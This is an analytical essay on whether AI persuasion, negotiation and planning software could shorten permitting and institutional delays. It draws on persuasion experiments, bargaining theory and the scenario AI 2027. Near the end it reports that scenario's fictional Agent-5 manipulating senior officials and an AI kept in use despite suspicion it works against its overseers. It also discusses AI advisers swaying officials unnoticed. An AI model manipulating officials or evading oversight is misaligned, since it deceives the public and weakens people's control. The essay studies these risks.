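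A company also loses bargaining power once it has built a factory, because it can no longer threaten to go elsewhere, and the host can then raise taxes or withhold the next permit. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Tesla's Shanghai plant accounts for nearly half of the company's car deliveries worldwide, according to the zone that hosts it, so a quarrel with the city would hurt Tesla badly.

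A new government can also abolish the zone. Honduras let investors set up nearly self-governing zones under a 2013 law, and an American company founded one called Próspera on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, and the supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company is claiming almost $11 billion in compensation.

Neighbours often object more once a project is running, and their anger can slow the next one. In 2024 residents of Grünheide voted against clearing more forest for Tesla. The vote was not binding, but the company had to scale back its expansion plan. In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is finishing a huge data centre campus, average rents have risen by nearly 50 percent in a year, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*.

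### Does competition loosen the rules everywhere?

Officials who want investment know that developers can build elsewhere. If one state approves a power plant in four months, officials in a neighbouring state may feel pressure to match that speed. Eventually the rules could loosen everywhere, and developers would have little need to move.

Texas offers some evidence that a project can escape the wait by building elsewhere. Its environmental agency ended its pause on data centre permits more than three weeks before the grid operator's audit was due. Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम* reports that the agency then issued three air permits, one for a gas plant at SpaceX's planned $24 billion computing complex in Boca Chica. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who wants tighter rules, takes office in January. The head of ERock said that Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia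 were ready to take projects if Texas became stricter. His company supplies generators to data centres, so he would gain if officials believed him.

But voters in one of the most welcoming states had just elected Hinojosa, and councils elsewhere have rejected data centres. When far more developers want to build than a state can supply with power, officials can reject some without running short of projects. The Texas queue is so long that officials there might welcome losing a few projects to Oklahoma.

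Federal law also limits how far states can relax environmental rules. Mississippi was willing to treat turbines on trailers as mobile, but residents could still sue under the Clean Air Act. The economists John List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality even after the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy in the 1980s. Many people had expected a race to weaken standards.

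Competition therefore seems to make some places fast, but not all. A company that wants one data centre may need only one willing county. Doubling an economy's stock of factories every year would require many more willing counties, and each new factory would use up some of the land, power and goodwill that made those counties fast.

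## Has AI persuasion or negotiation shortened any real decision?

A company that has to build in a particular place can't avoid the people who decide there, but it could save time by persuading them sooner. AI systems have already been more persuasive than expert humans in experiments, but the researchers measured opinions, small donations and petition signatures, not how long officials took to decide.

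### Debate champions against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent a median of 14 minutes in a text chat with a person or an AI model that tried to change their mind, then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

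The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
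| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It answered within a second and averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Writing fast may matter less with a planning officer, who already has a thousand-page file and months to read it.

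In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Not every study finds that AI has an advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. However, the experiment used an older model and compared it with professionally made videos, not with a stranger typing in a chat window.

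### Opinions drift back

Most of the change in participants' opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

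Earlier studies followed people for only a month or two, which made the effects look more durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the initial change in their views. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a smaller experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect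 may be different in a real campaign.

A developer who wins over a council member at the start of a two-year review can't count on that support lasting until the vote. The developer could talk to the member again just before the vote, or every month, but these studies did not test whether repeated conversations make a change of opinion last.

False claims could also delay a developer. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check 466,769 AI claims and rated 81 percent accurate. The most persuasive settings were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to argue with facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. An opponent's lawyer has more time and a stronger reason to check, and a court may overturn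 a permit that rests on a false claim.

### Getting people to act

A developer needs an official to sign a permit, which takes more than a change of opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

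Of the eight approaches tested, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. AI may therefore be better at getting sympathisers to turn up at a hearing than at persuading a hostile council member to vote yes. Both sides can use it this way, and hearings take longer when more people speak.

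Signing a petition also carries little risk. An official who approves an unpopular power plant may lose an election or a promotion, and participants in the experiments described here faced no such risk.

### Bargaining with and between machines

Negotiation is closer than persuasion to what a developer does with landowners, suppliers and conservation groups. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents tended to get better results, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. The cases were invented, so no one's land or job was at stake.

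*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and simpler statistical agents in the same trading game. People and language models made similar gains overall, but the language models offered more cautious trades, which other players rejected less often. Fewer rejections could mean fewer rounds of talks in a real negotiation, but an agent that avoids rejection by conceding more could cost its owner money.

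In a 2021 pilot in Canada, Walmart used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of them, in 11 days on average. The time saved is hard to estimate because Walmart had often given smaller suppliers standard terms without negotiating. The pilot is still the closest of these examples to a faster real decision, but it covered terms such as payment timing and discounts, between companies that already did business with each other. Faster negotiation may not help when a family would refuse any offer to put a power line on its land.

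### Statements that a group can accept

AI can also work for the whole group instead of one side. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that helps people with different opinions find common ground. Participants first write down their views. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each. The participants then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

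The tests involved 5,734 UK residents in spring 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators more than 56 percent of the time. The revised statements also included criticism from the minority instead of reflecting only the majority's view. But preferring one wording to another is much easier than giving up a veto. A county board may agree on a fair summary of its dispute over a data centre and still vote against the project.

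*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) looks at where such systems could fit into government, and suggests that an AI mediator could also list what a group agrees and disagrees on, as an agenda for its next discussion. That might save a planning board a meeting, but the idea still needs a trial with a real board.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. They could finish a debate in minutes, but the members of a planning board would still have to vote and might not feel bound by what their representatives had agreed.

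### Software in the permit office

Most AI tools now used for approvals speed up document work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which assembled the NEPA documents that Zapatka and Landau analysed, is developing a set of tools called PermitAI. According to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025), officials at several agencies were testing a tool that sorts public comments by concern and shows where each concern appears in the letters.

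PNNL has also tested how well AI agents draft sections of environmental impact statements. The Department of Energy estimates that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. PNNL (2026) says the systems still need human oversight. If drafting took half of a 2.2-year review, a 15 percent saving would shorten the review by about two months. The developer would gain those two months only if drafting was on the critical path.

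In England, Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, which summarises responses to public consultations. MHCLG Digital, part of the government department that funded the work, reports in *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours for staff. Five more authorities then tried the tool, with efficiency gains of around 90 percent, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

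Those 18.5 hours are about two and a half working days. The three consultations were on supplementary planning guidance, and English rules give the public at least four weeks to comment on it. The tool therefore saves staff a lot of work but can shorten each consultation by only about a day. It could save more time if the responses would otherwise wait weeks for an officer to become free.

Another English project does aim to shorten decisions. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing a prototype, built with Google DeepMind and others, for applications such as loft conversions. It sorts and summarises applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* reports that the government wants to cut the average time per case from eight weeks to four. The tool is in early testing,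 and an officer will still approve every assessment. Neighbours normally get 21 days to comment, so a four-week decision would leave about a week for everything else.

Some American cities check building plans automatically. In 2025 Los Angeles introduced software from Archistar for people rebuilding after that January's fires. It compares a house plan with building and zoning rules, so the owner can correct mistakes before an official sees them. This could remove a round of corrections after the official's review, which may save more time than speeding up the review itself.

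### Software for objectors

Residents also have AI tools for opposing projects. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, a service that charges £45 to scan a planning application and produce objections based on planning policy. It also writes speeches for committee hearings. Another service sells objection letters for £99. One of Objector's founders argues that it helps residents who can't afford a planning consultant, which is a fair point, since developers nearly always have one.

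The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that councils in England say they are starting to receive more AI-written comments. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, in the newsletter longwall, describes an extreme case in which one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, against a housing scheme in the Midlands. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement. This one case doesn't show how common the problem is or how many days of delay it caused.

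*AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), a law firm's commentary, also describes very long AI-written submissions with factual errors. Haycock writes that many residents used to sign one letter, but AI makes it easy to send the same or a very similar letter many times. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, tightened its guidance in September 2026. People who use AI must now explain what they used it for and how they checked the result, and take responsibility for its accuracy. In examinations of large infrastructure projects, the examiners can reject a submission that doesn't disclose its use of AI.

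Telling an inspector that AI wrote an argument may help them decide what to check, but it probably won't make the argument less convincing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages changed readers' views of a policy by almost ten points on average, and telling readers that AI had written the messages did not significantly change that effect.

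Officials are responding with their own software. According to RICS Land Journal, the Financial Times presented the English planning prototype as a counter to the many AI-written objections. The Planning Inspectorate lets councils and applicants summarise comments with AI but requires them to supply the originals.

### How faster argument can lengthen a procedure

A small increase in the work per application can create a backlog. Suppose a planning office receives 95 applications a month and can decide 100. If longer objections add 20 percent to the average work per application, the office can decide only about 83, and the backlog grows by about 12 a month. After a year, about 140 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits about seven weeks for the office to reach theirs. Applicants whose neighbours don't object also have to wait, unless the office handles simple cases separately.

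If software then cut the work on each case by 20 percent, the office could decide 104 applications a month and the backlog would shrink. The result depends on which side's tools improve faster and on how much of the work officials are allowed to leave to software. Software can sort 1,000 letters into 30 concerns in minutes, but checking one of those concerns may mean sending an ecologist to look for bats.

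A fast exchange of arguments can also trigger waits fixed by law. Suppose an objector's software finds a gap in a traffic study, and the applicant's software fills it overnight. If the change is important enough, the authority has to publish the new study and give people another 21 days to comment. An objector may then find a gap in the new version. Three such rounds add 63 days, even if each side writes its part in a day. At Grünheide, where chatbots played no part, German officials twice had to put Tesla's changed plans out for inspection again.

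Some of this extra time could prevent a longer delay later. If an objection exposes a real error before the decision, the applicant can correct it, whereas the same error might delay the project by years if a court found it afterwards. Haycock notes that a single good point can affect a decision, while 100 poor ones are unlikely to have much influence.

A large number of comments doesn't always slow a decision. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The commission extended the comment period by two weeks and still voted that December, seven months after proposing the repeal. It could easily group millions of the comments because they repeated the same text. AI can word each comment differently, so an agency that has to find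 and answer every new point may need longer.

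## How far could a superhuman persuader or negotiator cut the delay?

Nobody has yet measured an AI system speeding up an official decision by arguing well, so any estimate of what a much better system could do rests on assumptions. A good argument helps with only some of the five kinds of waiting.

| Kind of waiting | What could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Work on documents | Software that drafts and checks | Field surveys, such as counting nesting birds in spring |
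| Queueing | Faster examiners, fewer weak applications, or a better place in the queue | Work on earlier cases |
| Deliberation | Persuasion, or a design that removes the objection | Reading, meetings and votes |
| Contest | A settlement | A judge's ruling, if one side won't settle |
| Waits fixed by law | Only a waiver or a change of law | The full period, if nobody changes it |

If an AI system persuades a grid operator to study one data centre first, the projects it overtakes in the queue usually wait longer. Once every applicant has an equally good system, none of them gains. The system can do more by offering something in return. For example, it might promise to cut the data centre's power use when the lines are full, or buy a connection that another owner no longer needs.

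A settlement works only with opponents who want something the developer can give, such as money, a different route or quieter fans.

### An eight-year project

An imaginary power plant takes 96 months to complete, and each step starts only when the previous one ends. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step, in months | Today | Fast drafting | Shorter queue, deliberation and contest as well | Full waiver |
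|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Queue | 24 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Deliberation | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Contest | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed waits | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mobilising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Building | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 96 | 79 | 49 | 27 |

Fast drafting saves 17 months and needs no persuasion. Cutting the queue to six months and halving deliberation and contest saves another 30, 18 of them from the queue. If the queue stayed at 24 months, perhaps because the grid company was waiting for transformers, the project would take 67 months instead of 49.

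If the AI won over every board on the first day and settled every lawsuit as soon as it was filed, but could not shorten the connection queue, the project would take 55 months. A perfect persuader would therefore save less time than a moderately good one that could also get the plant connected sooner.

A full waiver leaves 27 months of work, with three months to gather workers and equipment and two years to build. Getting the waiver adds to that. If it took 22 months, the total would be 49, the same as the ordinary route. A governor may be able to waive rules within a day, as Pennsylvania's did after the I-95 collapse, but the 2026 permitting Act took up to two years. A developer with a single project would gain little from waiting for a law like that, although it would also help every later project.

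### Bargaining when both sides know everything

Much of the time that projects lose to deliberation and disputes is spent bargaining. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the best-known model of bargaining, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The player who receives an offer either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round.

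Suppose a developer and a landowner would gain $1 million between them from a deal today, and each values a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, where d is slightly below 1. Whoever makes an offer can keep a share x. The other side could get x by refusing and making the next offer, but that is worth only d times x today, so an offer of d times x is just enough. The two shares have to add up to the whole:

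x + dx = 1, so x = 1/(1 + d)

With a discount factor d of 0.9, the side that makes the first offer proposes to keep about 53 percent and give the other side 47 percent. If both sides know all this and reason correctly, the other side accepts that offer and they lose no time.

Patience matters more than eloquence in this model. If the developer values the next round at 0.8 and the landowner at 0.95, the developer keeps only

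(1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21

even when it makes the first offer. In another version, where each round costs each side a fixed amount, a player who moves first and has the lower cost takes the whole pie. A company with superhuman AI might be in a weak position here. If it can build in months what others build in years, each month of talks costs it more, and a landowner who knows this can charge for it.

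In this model, a superhuman negotiator saves no time, because any two rational people would already settle at once. Real talks often last months, so the model must leave something out. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that it omits any relationship between the two sides apart from the deal itself. For example, a county that gives in quickly to one data centre may have to deal with ten more. A larger omission is that people hide what they would accept.

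### Why secrets cause delay

Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) considers one buyer and one seller of a single object, such as a strip of land. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are statistically independent, and either could turn out to be higher. Both people are free to walk away, and nobody else puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the land more than the seller does.

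Suppose the buyer would pay up to $800,000 and the seller would accept $500,000. If a mediator charged the buyer the seller's minimum and paid the seller the buyer's maximum, neither could get a better price by lying. But the buyer would pay $500,000 and the seller would receive $800,000, so somebody else would have to supply the remaining $300,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer rule avoids the need for outside money.

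If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $250,000 above the seller's. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales never happen. These are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 84 percent of the possible gains.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, a single take-it-or-leave-it price can secure at least half the possible gains from trade, even when each side keeps its value secret. A fixed price involves no haggling, so a developer can save time by accepting that some deals will fail. That suits a company buying any five farms out of fifty, but not one whose power line has to cross all fifty.

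The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to each side whether or not the sale goes through. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds natural examples in which dropping that assumption makes efficient trade possible, so the theorem doesn't apply to every real negotiation.

Secrets cause delay because waiting can make a claim believable when words alone wouldn't. Suppose a developer offers $1 million for a farm. An owner who would secretly take $300,000 would gain $700,000 from the sale, while one who needs $900,000 would gain only $100,000. If six months of waiting costs each of them 5 percent of that gain, the first loses $35,000 and the second $5,000. Either could claim to need $900,000, but the claim is more believable after six months of holding out, because an owner who really needs that price loses less by waiting.

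Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, analysed a case where both sides have secrets and use delay in this way. Bargainers who expect large gains concede early. The secrets delay some trades, but every worthwhile trade eventually happens.

Faster offers may not remove this delay. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found that it survives even when the parties can answer each other almost instantly, because a bargainer can choose to stay silent. But Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, describes research on wage talks in which private information alone doesn't explain long strikes if both sides can make offers very often and can't commit to holding out. He found that even a small gap between offers can make substantial strikes possible. An AI negotiator that replies within a second might therefore end some disputes much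 sooner but make no difference to others.

### Could a machine learn what the other side would accept?

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including one run by a brilliant and trusted mediator. It therefore applies to an AI mediator that knows only what the parties choose to tell it. To overcome this limit, the AI would need information from another source.

A superhuman negotiator might work out a landowner's true minimum from sale records, her debts and the way she writes, and offer slightly more on the first day. With her minimum no longer secret, the talks would be closer to Rubinstein's case, where rational people settle at once. This is a good reason to think skill at reading people would save time.

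The landowner can protect herself, however, by sending a lawyer with fixed instructions, refusing to talk, or using an AI system of her own. If she finds out that the developer calculated the minimum she would accept, she may refuse out of anger. A council member may have no minimum to discover, because he hasn't yet decided what he thinks.

A very rich developer could buy out nearly all the owners at once by offering one generous price, without working out what each would accept. If a finished data centre would earn millions of dollars a day, the site is almost certainly worth more to the developer than to any of its present owners. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it assumes that either side might value the site more. An owner who guesses how much the developer could afford may still hold out for more, and offering money to the officials who decide would be bribery.

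### Lobbyists, zones and converted car factories

People who expect AI to overcome slow institutions usually picture it persuading a few powerful people to suspend the rules for everyone, rather than winning over one planning board after another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists social manipulation among six skills that could give an AI system great power. A system with no physical presence could recruit people to act for it, and could persuade governments and organisations to adopt its plans. If he is right, a machine could make slow institutions move faster by changing the minds of the people in them.

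*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about how this could happen. A fictional company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-5, a system that becomes an adviser to senior officials in late 2027. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying extremely well, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that it could convince anybody of anything. They think the plot would hold even if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

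In the story, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive red tape. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. New medicines still move very slowly through the US drug regulator, though faster than ever before.

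Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) why governments might agree to this. Suppose full automation would make an economy grow by 50 percent a year and a half-hearted version by 25 percent. If two countries started level, after three years one economy would be about 1.7 times the size of the other. A government with a rival close behind might then waive the rules without any remarkable persuasion. This argument is stronger than any claim about persuasive skill, though it depends on officials believing the growth figures.

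Alexander also argues that it is probably possible to be more persuasive than any human. Charisma seems to vary along a bell curve, and the most charismatic person alive is the most extreme case in a large population. It would be an odd coincidence if that person were also as charismatic as it is possible to be. The argument makes superhuman charm plausible, but it doesn't show how much time it would save.

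Kokotajlo described the first stage of production to podcast host Rodriguez in September 2025. A rich AI company would buy car factories, or team up with their owners, and convert them to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. It would pay millions of people to work in the zones, and AI would coach unskilled workers through their phones. Conversion could avoid many approvals and much of the building, because a car factory already has an industrial site and a grid connection. However, both may be too small for the new work. xAI ran short of power when it moved into an old factory in Memphis.

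Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, a bomber factory the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, the factory was making a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, so the example shows how long a large industrial project can take when hardly anyone is in its way. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent planners could make a similar change in about one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical.

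### Institutions as speed limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei counts laws, habits and the behaviour of governments among the limits that AI would have to get around gradually, for example by helping to improve clinical trials or to create places where trials involve less bureaucracy. He adds that it should do so ethically. A persuader that may not lie, threaten or bribe can use only good arguments and fair offers, which rules out some of the faster routes.

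Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect institutions to be a stronger constraint. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Few people need persuading that new equipment would be better, so a more persuasive case for it would probably change little.

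Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success in raising donations counts slightly against this, but the sums were pennies. The prediction matters less for permits than it seems to, because waiving a rule is often in an official's interest. For example, a governor who reopens a motorway early becomes more popular. A persuader could therefore get many rules waived even if the prediction is right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

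The other side will also have AI. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that a lawyer's work is valuable when it is better than the opponent's. If both sides become more productive, they may do far more work to reach the same result. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom the paper cites, roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. He also calculates that moving all US civil legal aid money to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent.

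Suppose a court that used to receive and decide 100 cases a month now receives 200 and can decide 130. After a year, 840 cases are waiting, and a new case waits more than six months for a judge. That delay would cancel the six months the imaginary power plant saved by halving the time it spent being contested.

Judges could use AI too, and Curl and colleagues mention an early report that it is helping Brazilian courts decide cases faster. As a value judgement, Curl and colleagues want people to keep making the decisions, which limits how fast a court can go. A government that didn't share that judgement could have much faster courts.

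Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who expect advanced AI to clear away "the dross and cruft of human institutions". Their complaint is fair when a procedure protects someone, as a hearing protects people who live beside a power plant. But a superhuman persuader might well persuade people to abolish the procedures that protect almost nobody.

### One official with the power to waive

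The argument that institutions limit how fast things can be built is weakest where one person can suspend the rules, as with American border barriers and the new bridge in Genoa. A persuader would then need to win over only that person instead of each approving body. The waiver also removes waiting periods fixed by law, which a planning board couldn't shorten even if it supported the project.

The faster a builder can work, the more it gains from persuading someone to waive the rules. If AI let the power plant's builders work four times as fast, the top of the range Davidson and Hadshar use for new factories, two years of building would become six months. The 49-month project would then take 31 months, or nine with the waiver. The waiver would make the project about 3.4 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times at today's building speed.

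Few officials can waive every approval a power plant needs, though. A governor can't suspend federal environmental law, and a president has little say over a county's zoning. If the waiver left the 24-month grid queue in place, and lenders wouldn't fund construction until the connection was certain, the project would take 51 months. That is slightly longer than it would take with no waiver and a six-month queue.

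Concentrating power in one official also helps rival persuaders. Suppose a governor has a 50 percent chance of granting a waiver, and a developer's AI can quadruple the odds. The chance rises to 80 percent, but falls back to 50 if opponents have an equally good system. The developer therefore benefits most while it has a better system than anyone else, and might try to get its waiver before the others catch up. Opponents can also ask the same official to stop a project. Governor Abbott held up data centres across Texas with only an order.

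Distrust is another obstacle. An official who suspects manipulation can refuse to deal with the system, check its claims with a competitor's model, or hand the decision to a committee. In *AI 2027*, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and only 25 percent approve, so the president goes against most voters by siding with the company. The story's outcome also depends on a committee of ten, which votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system that some researchers believe is working against them. If two members had switched sides, the committee would have voted to stop using it.

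An AI adviser can persuade officials more easily than an AI lobbyist can, because officials come to it with questions and may not think of its answers as lobbying. Asking a second AI system offers some protection, but much less if the whole government uses the same one.

The official also has to stay persuaded, or at least stay in office, until the project is finished. An adviser that talks to the official every day might keep the official's opinion from fading. Courts may have time to rule on the waiver. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so a project that takes 27 months will run through at least one national election.
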